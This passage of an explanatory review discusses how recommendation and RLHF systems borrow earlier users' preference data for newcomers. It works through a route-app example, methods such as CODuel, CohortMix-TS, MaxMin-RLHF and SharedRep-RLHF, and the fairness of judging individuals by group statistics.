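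The numerical simulation shows a similar pattern. CODuel removed 76–85% of the excess regret of learning alone when there were two types of user, 33–64% with eight types, and 24–28% when preferences followed a single bell curve. Earlier users help most when a newcomer has exactly the same preferences as many of them, because a few choices then reveal the rest of the newcomer's preferences.

The route app shows what we lose by using a normal distribution when users really fall into distinct types. The normal distribution that matches the average and spread of the app's two types gives the reward difference d a mean of −0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.99.

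| Quiet choices in a row | Chance that the next is quiet: types | Chance that the next is quiet: bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 31% |
| 1 | 45% | 42% |
| 2 | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% |

The predictions start out close together, but those based on types approach type B's 80% much faster. Most of the bell curve's probability lies between the two types, where there are no users, so a type B user counts as an extreme case. If preferences varied continuously, the type-based predictions would be too high. They would reach 75% after three quiet choices, even though most people who made those choices were only mildly fond of quiet routes.

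Discrete types are therefore useful when the population has them, but borrowing from earlier users can work without them. Puech and colleagues didn't test the exact predictive rule with several types that have no spread, so their results don't settle how that rule would do on the tutoring data. A single tight group did poorly, which is a reason to let members of a type differ. A service could choose between types and a bell curve as the gate does, by predicting each new user's choices with both and keeping whichever has predicted better so far.

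### When newcomers differ from the earlier users

Borrowing earlier users' data becomes risky when new users differ from them. Puech and colleagues measured this with a reference method that had complete knowledge of the eight students used for design and tried to work out which of them each newcomer was. It scored 54 when those eight students returned with new questions, but 23, 32 and 33 on the three test sets of new students. The 23, for the eight new recurring students, was below the 30 scored by learning about each student without borrowed data. CODuel also scored 54 with the original eight students, although it had to learn about them from scratch.

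Suppose the route app launches in a city where every quiet rate from 0 to 100% is equally common, but keeps its counts of 85 and 15. After a newcomer's first three choices, its average EVD would be 0.23, compared with 0.11 if it used only those choices. The extra loss comes entirely from people who choose the quiet route twice and the fast route once, because the app still recommends the fast route to them.

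Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, varied how well earlier users matched new ones. Their system, CohortMix-TS, recommends quiz questions and learns a fixed number of user groups from an earlier year's players, with no option for a new group. A newcomer starts with a probability of belonging to each group, based on known information such as their university faculty. The system then averages the groups' success rates on each kind of question and counts the average as ten answers, however many earlier players it came from, so the newcomer's own answers can soon outweigh it.

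When earlier and new users had the same preferences, starting from the earlier users' data helped both the average user and the worst-served users. At the 90th percentile, total regret was 19.6 lower than when starting from scratch. When the earlier preferences gave no indication of the new ones, the average early result was still slightly better than starting from scratch, but the worst-served users did worse, with total regret 12.3 higher at the 90th percentile. A stronger prior increased the early gain when preferences matched and reduced it when they didn't.

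*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tests a method that doesn't use explicit types. The method trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on many people's choices to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones. The training data came from two clusters of simulated people, and the test added a third. For a simplified network, accuracy fell from 93.6% on people from the two original clusters to 78.3% on people from the new one. For GPT-2, a small language model, it fell from 92.5% to 69.4%.

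The paper also proves that adaptation can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. The proof concerns a network with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's main operation, in which training can adjust only one matrix, U. From M choices, this network computes

log-odds of next choice = μᵀ U φ, with μ = (1/M) Σ_j z_j φ_j

Here φ_j is the difference between the two options' features in choice j, φ is the same difference for the next choice, and z_j is +1 or −1 depending on the option chosen. In the route app, μ is the share of quiet choices minus the share of fast ones, and U is a single number. Type A has μ = −0.6 and d = −1.39, and type B has μ = 0.6 and d = 1.39, so training gives U = 2.31, which fits both exactly. A new user who chooses the quiet route 95% of the time has μ = 0.9. The network predicts log-odds of 2.08, or an 89% chance of choosing the quiet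 route, and more demonstrations never correct this error.

The theorem states that in some populations this network stays wrong about some people. It doesn't support the broader claim in the paper's introduction that two-way choices contain too little information, even for expressive networks. In the route app, the logarithm of 0.95/0.05 gives the correct reward difference, 2.94, and logistic regression does the same with several features. The error comes from using a fixed linear formula where the true relationship is curved. GPT-2 isn't restricted to such a formula, so its poor result is better evidence that training on two kinds of people doesn't prepare a network for a third.

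The paper's remedy is to record how long people take to choose. It assumes that evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold. People then decide faster when they care more, and the difference in reward δ is

δ = E[z] / (2E[t])

where E[z] is the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, and E[t] is the average response time. With response times, accuracy on the new kind of people rose to 89.1% for the simplified network and 87.5% for GPT-2. Response times could also help to tell a weak preference followed carefully from a strong one followed carelessly. Under this model the careful person takes longer, but the paper fixes the threshold and so doesn't use this.

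One newcomer's response times are hard to use. In the paper's units, the average time is 0.25 for an indifferent person and 0.22 for a type B user, so telling them apart requires precise averages. In the theory, these come from averaging over many people who share the same reward, but a newcomer of unknown type has no such group.

### How much of the evidence comes from real people

Most of these results come from simulated users. Choi and Kim used data from real game players but measured only how well their method grouped them. In Puech and colleagues' test, one language model simulated all the students, and its judgements supplied both the choices and the utilities for scoring them. Two of the researchers also judged 204 pairs of answers as they thought the described student would. The model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the researchers agreed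 with each other 70% of the time. CODuel also ranked first when the test was repeated with a second model as judge. These checks suggest that the simulated choices are plausible given the descriptions, but one of the two researchers had written the descriptions, and neither check involved actual students.

The best evidence from real choices in this group of papers is a small experiment in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. It used 42 people's choices between pairs of gambles, each of which gave one of two foods at random. The researchers trained GPT-2 on most participants' choices and tested it on a few other participants, whom they treated as a new type.

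| Earlier choices from the new people | Accuracy, choices only | Accuracy, choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so four choices gave little information. Response times helped more as the number of choices grew. The experiment did not include a learner that used only the new participants' choices, so it doesn't show whether the other participants' data helped.

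Lebedeva and colleagues tested their system on real users in a 25-day university quiz. They first simulated the quiz with players modelled on its 2024 and 2025 records, and using the 2024 players' data gave 6% less regret than starting from scratch. The two years' players were very similar, which made this a favourable case for using earlier data, but the gain was still much smaller than in Puech and colleagues' test.

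In the live quiz, the researchers randomly assigned 713 registrants to receive either CohortMix-TS's questions or random ones, but only 385 answered any. The main result compares early and late performance for 52 of the 96 people who were active in both periods. Their share of correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points with CohortMix-TS and fell by 1.7 with random questions, a difference of 6.2 points (95% interval 0.5 to 11.9). Among all 96, the difference was 3.3 points and could easily be due to chance. About the same proportion of each group took part.

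Even a clear result from this experiment wouldn't have shown whether earlier users' data helps a newcomer. The control group received random questions, so the comparison combines the benefit of using that data with the benefit of learning from each person's own answers. A direct test would give half of the newcomers a system that uses earlier users' data and the other half the same system without it.

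The test needs many newcomers because the expected difference is small. In the route app, the recommendation after three choices is wrong for 8.0% of newcomers with borrowing and 10.4% without it. Even if the app could check whether each recommendation was right, it would need about 2,300 newcomers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

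## How the rule treats people unlike the majority

After three choices, the app misclassifies 8.0% of newcomers. More than nine in ten of those misclassified are type B users, who make up only 15% of newcomers.

### Fewer mistakes overall, more for the minority

Suppose 1,000 people join the app, 850 of type A and 150 of type B, and the app uses hard assignment after three choices. If it starts with equal weights for the two types, it assigns each person to the type that matches the route they chose at least twice. If it starts with the counts of 85 and 15, it assigns people to type B only when they chose the quiet route all three times.

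| Starting weights | Type A users misfiled | Type B users misfiled | All users misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88 (10.4%) | 16 (10.4%) | 104 (10.4%) |
| User counts | 7 (0.8%) | 73 (48.8%) | 80 (8.0%) |

The two rules disagree only about people who chose the quiet route twice and the fast route once. About 140 people did this, 82 of type A and 58 of type B. Their choices are identical, so the app has to assign them all the same type, which will be wrong for those of the other type.

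More choices narrow the gap between the groups, but not steadily. The error for type B rises from 36% after two choices to 49% after three, then falls to 26% after five. It rises at the third choice because one fast choice after two quiet ones moves a user back to type A. The third choice still lowers the overall error, from 8.8% to 8.0%, because it corrects more mistakes about type A users than it adds about type B users.

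The app takes even longer to recognise a person whose type it has never seen. After three choices, someone who takes each route half the time has an 87.5% chance of being assigned to type A, and is otherwise assigned to type B. No sequence of 20 choices makes a new type the most probable, and after 40 the app recognises only 65% of such people as a new type. The wrong assignment doesn't harm an indifferent user on this choice, since both routes suit them equally well, but it does harm a user who wants the quiet route only by day.

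### The case for the majority default

If 15% of newcomers really are type B, any rule that sorts people by the same three choices will misclassify at least 80 in 1,000. Using equal weights also involves an assumption, that half of all newcomers are type B. Gershman and Cikara (2022) argue more generally, in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, that even an ideal observer needs a bias towards some conclusions when there is too little data to settle the matter. Such a bias reduces average error but makes the remaining errors systematic.

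The defence is stronger if the app uses soft assignment. For someone with two quiet choices and one fast one, the app gives type B a weight of 41%, leaving out the small weight on a new type. Of the 140 people with those choices, 58 are type B, which is also 41%. Weights that match the actual frequencies are called calibrated. Flatter starting weights break this match. With equal starting weights, the app would give the same people an 80% chance of being type B.

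Giving every unusual person their own type would also be hard in practice. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Kim and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can't easily do all that for each user's separate policy, so their method lets the manufacturer fix the number of types.

### What calibration leaves out

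Calibration is judged across people whose choices look the same to the app, so it doesn't ensure similar accuracy for both types. After three choices, the app puts an average weight of 94% on the correct type for type A users, but 63% for type B users. On average, it gives type B users a 58% chance of choosing the quiet route next, when the true chance is 80%. For type A users, it gives 24% instead of 20%. Because type A has many more members, the small overestimates for them exactly balance the large underestimates for type B, and the average prediction is right.

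Whether the counts minimise mistakes also depends on the accuracy of the 15% estimate. If more than 20% of newcomers were type B, most people with two quiet choices and one fast one would be type B, and equal weights would misclassify fewer people. The estimate is based on 15 users out of 100, so its standard error is 3.6 percentage points, and the true share could plausibly be 20% even if those 100 were a random sample.

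The counts may not come from a random sample, because they include only people who stayed. Suppose half of the people the app assigns to the wrong type delete it before it records them. Of 150 type B arrivals, 113 would remain, against 847 of 850 type A arrivals, and type B's recorded share would be 11.8% instead of 15%. Poor service would then be part of the reason type B looks rare.

The app also has less data on what a small group wants. If every earlier user made three choices, the standard error of the quiet rate is 2.5 percentage points for type A and 6 for type B. Kim and colleagues found that a reward model can overfit when its group temporarily has only a few users, which then disrupts the next round of assignments. Their remedy, leaky updating, gives every non-member a small weight ν when fitting a group's reward. This makes the fit more stable, but it pulls small groups' estimates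 towards the majority's. With ν = 0.1, the 255 choices of type A users would count as 25.5 choices in fitting type B, and type B's estimated quiet rate would fall from 80% to 58%, while type A's would rise only from 20% to 21%.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Compared with equal weights, weighting by the counts misfiles 82 fewer type A users but 58 more type B users, so equal weights do less harm overall if misfiling a type B user is more than 1.42 times as bad as misfiling a type A user. As with wrong recommendations, the two harms could easily differ by that much.

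### Judging individuals by group statistics

Some people would object to the rule even if its numbers were perfectly accurate, because it judges a newcomer partly by what other people chose. Philosophers discuss this objection in terms of a requirement to treat people as individuals. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen describe a college admissions officer who barely looks at an applicant's CV and rejects him because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate.

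Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we treat someone as an individual when we take into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about groups. The officer fails to do this because he ignored the CV. On this account, the route app should start from its counts. Hard assignment is more difficult to defend, because it ignores the 41% chance that someone is type B. An app arguably fails too if it could find out the user's type with one easy question and doesn't ask it.

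In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Benjamin Eidelson objects that this reduces a particular wrong between people to a general duty to be careful with evidence. He agrees that the requirement doesn't forbid generalisation, but holds that it demands respect for a person's autonomy, meaning their standing to decide for themselves how to act. The officer's mistake was to treat group membership as settling what the applicant would do. David Wasserman defended a similar view in 1991 and applied the objection to a person's own past as well, since people can also break with that. The objection also applies to the app, because its model assumes that a newcomer's reward function never changes.

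Munch and Knudsen share Eidelson's objection to the first account. Against the second, they argue that wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy without necessarily disregarding their individuality. They propose that we pay attention to people as agents, whose actions come from their beliefs, desires and intentions. Judging someone by a social category such as race or gender, without evidence about these, does not do this.

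Under this proposal, it matters how the groups are formed. The route app builds its types from people's choices, which are evidence of what they want. A system that also uses demographic information to set a newcomer's starting weights, as CohortMix-TS does with university faculty, is closer to the admissions officer's reasoning until the newcomer starts choosing.

The two main accounts disagree most clearly when a fact about someone's background would improve the predictions. Suppose people from one postcode are more often type B. Lippert-Rasmussen's account requires the app to use the postcode if it is relevant and available. Eidelson's allows this only if the app leaves room for the person to differ from that pattern. An adjustable starting guess seems to satisfy both accounts when the app is suggesting a route that the user can ignore. The dispute matters more when the decision is serious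 and hard to reverse, such as a college rejection.

### Why exceptions become separate types

Gershman and Cikara use the Chinese restaurant process to explain why people's stereotypes resist contrary evidence. They define a stereotype as a belief about how traits are distributed within a group. An observer in their model works out who belongs together and what each group is like at the same time. The observer puts someone who differs enough from a group into a separate one, which psychologists call subtyping, so the original stereotype survives.

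Simulated observers saw 6 or 30 people with two traits each. In one version, two people each had one trait that contradicted the stereotype. In the other, one person had two such traits. The model tended to keep the two milder exceptions in the group, which changed the stereotype, and to separate the single stronger one, which left the stereotype nearly intact. Earlier experiments with people had found the same pattern. With a larger group, the model's estimate of what was typical was more certain, so it separated exceptions more readily. Moderate exceptions changed the stereotype most, because the model separated extreme ones and mild ones differed little from the stereotype.

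The route app behaves similarly. Suppose each of the 85 type A users has chosen the quiet route two times out of ten. If one of them had instead chosen it all ten times, the app would give that person a 95% chance of being type B and a 5% chance of being a new type, and type A's quiet rate would stay at 20%. If the eight extra quiet choices had come from eight different people, the app would leave all of them in type A, and type A's quiet rate would rise to 20.9%.

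This separation keeps recommendations accurate for type A users. But a designer who looks only at type A sees a uniform group, while the people who don't fit are scattered over small types with little data. If each exception goes into a separate type, the description of the majority won't change, however many exceptions there are.

Gershman and Cikara also describe groups within groups, where a subgroup's average starts out near that of its parent group. A newcomer who shares type A's dislike of hills but prefers quiet routes could join a subgroup of type A, so the app wouldn't have to relearn that dislike. But if the app put someone with nothing in common with type A in such a subgroup, its first estimate of their preferences would be wrong.

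The simulations show that the process can produce these patterns. They are weaker evidence that people reason this way, because Gershman and Cikara checked only whether the effects went in the same direction as in earlier findings, and chose by hand which groupings the model considered.

### Training for the worst-served group

The tests of CODuel and CohortMix-TS didn't vary the size of a group to see how well its members fared. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, did so for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons between its answers. MaxMin-RLHF has a different aim from the rule for newcomers, since it trains one policy for everybody and doesn't try to find out each user's type. It works in three steps:

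1. It divides the people who made the comparisons into groups.
2. It fits a separate reward model r_u to each group u, using only that group's comparisons.
3. It trains the policy π to maximise the score of whichever group is currently worst off:

π = argmax_π min_u { E[r_u(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here x is the user's request, y is the model's answer, and the last term penalises the policy for moving too far from the original model π_ref.

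Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, training a model to write film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. As the minority's share of the data shrank, its score fell well below that of a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%.

The cause is in the second step, where the error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data from that group, so a small group gets an inaccurate model. The third step then protects the small group's interests as estimated by that model, which may not match what its members want. Giving a group more influence doesn't help much if its reward model is wrong. The 20% figure comes from this one experiment and isn't a general threshold.

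SharedRep-RLHF, the remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, assumes that groups have some values in common. It writes each group's reward as

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀ B w_u

where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the request and answer, the columns of B are a few shared traits, and w_u contains the group's weights on those traits. Everyone's data help to estimate B, so the small group's own data only have to determine a few weights. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest advantage when the minority was small. Both methods need to know who belongs to which group, or to work it out first. The remedy should also help less when a minority cares about something that nobody else does, because then only its own data can reveal that trait.

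The route app could use the worst-group approach for its first recommendation, before it knows anything about a newcomer. Recommending the fast route gives type A users no loss and type B users a loss of 1.39, for an average of 0.21. The compromise route gives them losses of 0.30 and 0.39, for an average of 0.31. It removes most of the minority's loss but raises the average by about half. Once the newcomer has made some choices, the app can use them to do better for both types.

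In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) object to worst-group training because its result depends on the arbitrary zero point of each type's rewards, as does the result of the worst-case rule for routes. They prove that, among rules that combine the types' rewards for one option at a time, only a weighted sum plus a constant can give the same ranking for every reward that fits the data. They recommend averaging over users and consider unequal weights hard to justify.

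The objection is sound, but the proof doesn't cover a rule that measures each type's loss relative to that type's own best option, as in the comparison of routes above, because such a rule depends on more than one option at a time. Averaging over users also gives a group that makes up 15% of users only 15% of the influence, which worst-group training is meant to prevent.

Shirali and colleagues show that a system that doesn't record who made each choice can't learn even the average reward. Standard training on anonymous comparisons tends to favour options that beat the alternatives most often, even if nobody likes them much. They illustrate this with a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. Ranking the four possible answers by how often each beats the others would put "C" first, although it was only the second or third preference of Republicans,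 Democrats and everyone else. Ranking them by average reward puts "D" first. These rankings were calculated from real people's survey answers, not by testing a trained model.

### Safeguards and their costs

When the app reports mistakes separately for each type, it has to group people by their true type, not the type it assigned them. If it groups them by assigned type, 92% of the people in each group belong there, and the two types look equally well served because the 73 misfiled type B users are only a small part of the type A group. The app can learn people's true types by following some newcomers for 20 choices, then check where it would have put them after three. Measuring the 49% error rate for type B to within a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 type B users, or about 670 newcomers. Even then, the check misses people who left early.

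The next table compares ways to reduce the error for type B.

| Rule | Type A misfiled | Type B misfiled | All misfiled | Extra questions per 1,000 newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User counts, three choices | 0.8% | 48.8% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Flatter weights or cost weighting | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0 |
| Two more choices from everyone | 0.7% | 26.3% | 4.5% | 2,000 |
| Up to two more choices from unclear cases | 1.2% | 24.2% | 4.6% | about 200 |

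**Flatter weights** change decisions abruptly when there are so few choices. After three choices, raising the counts to a power has no effect on hard assignment until the exponent drops below 0.8. Below that, the decisions are the same as with equal weights, so an exponent of 0.5 gives the same result as the uniform process here. As a precedent, *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models together and adds a penalty that is smallest when all the models have equal weight, which keeps one model from taking over the training. For a newcomer, the drawback of flatter weights is that they no longer match how common the types are.

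Cost weighting, which the app can already use to choose a recommendation, can reach the same decisions while keeping the original weights for prediction. Any cost ratio above 1.42 moves people with two quiet choices and one fast one into type B. But someone has to choose the ratio, and the people who could best say how bad the mistake is may already have left the app.

A minimum weight for the new type helps people who fit neither known type. CODuel keeps such a minimum, though it shrinks as more users arrive. If the route app never let the new type's starting weight fall below 10%, it would recognise an evenly split user after 16 choices instead of 28. But if it opened a new type whenever that was the most probable explanation after 20 choices, it would do so by mistake for about 9 of 1,000 ordinary newcomers. Alongside those 1,000, about ten users would be expected to have a new type, and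 the app would recognise only two of them. The mistakes would affect 4.3% of type B users and 0.3% of type A users, so most of the mistakes made to help the rarest users would affect the next smallest group. The app could reduce these mistakes by waiting until several similar users have appeared before it opens a type.

Delaying the assignment, by storing fractional counts instead of a single guess, prevents type A's count from drifting upwards. By itself it does little for the newcomer, because with equal costs the app recommends the same route after three choices whether it uses hard or soft assignment. The newcomer benefits when the app uses the delay to learn more. Asking everyone for two more choices nearly halves the error for type B, and asking only the 140 people whose choices are unclear achieves almost the same result with a tenth of the questions. The app needs to ask the second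 question only if the answer to the first is "quiet", since otherwise it would choose type A whatever the second answer was.

*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) supports choosing the extra questions carefully. Its method pools a person's data with those of users whose estimated preferences are similar enough. A strict standard of similarity leaves little data to learn from, while a loose one includes people with different preferences. The person is then asked for comparisons where the pooled data are least informative. The paper proves that if the existing data are lopsided, one such comparison can be worth as much as d ordinary ones, where d is the number of features that preferences depend on. In the experiments, chosen comparisons outperformed random ones by 58%, but they used 500 comparisons, far more than a newcomer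 would answer.

**Letting users see and change their type** gives the app information it can't get from three choices. The app could display "You seem to prefer fast routes" next to a button for changing it. If half of the misfiled people used the button, the error for type B would fall from 49% to 24%, about the same as with the 200 targeted questions. The app can allow for mistaken corrections. If people describe their own preference correctly 90% of the time, a statement that they prefer quiet routes multiplies the odds of type B by 9. That raises the weight on type B from 41% to 86% for someone with two quiet choices and one fast one.

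Letting users correct their assigned type also answers part of the autonomy objection, because they can depart from the group and from their own past choices. It requires a description of each type that people can understand, which is easy for two routes and hard when the reward is a neural network. The list of types also needs a "none of these" option for people whom no known type fits. Many people never open a settings page, and those who do may differ from the rest, so the app can't use the number of corrections to estimate how many people it has assigned to the wrong type.
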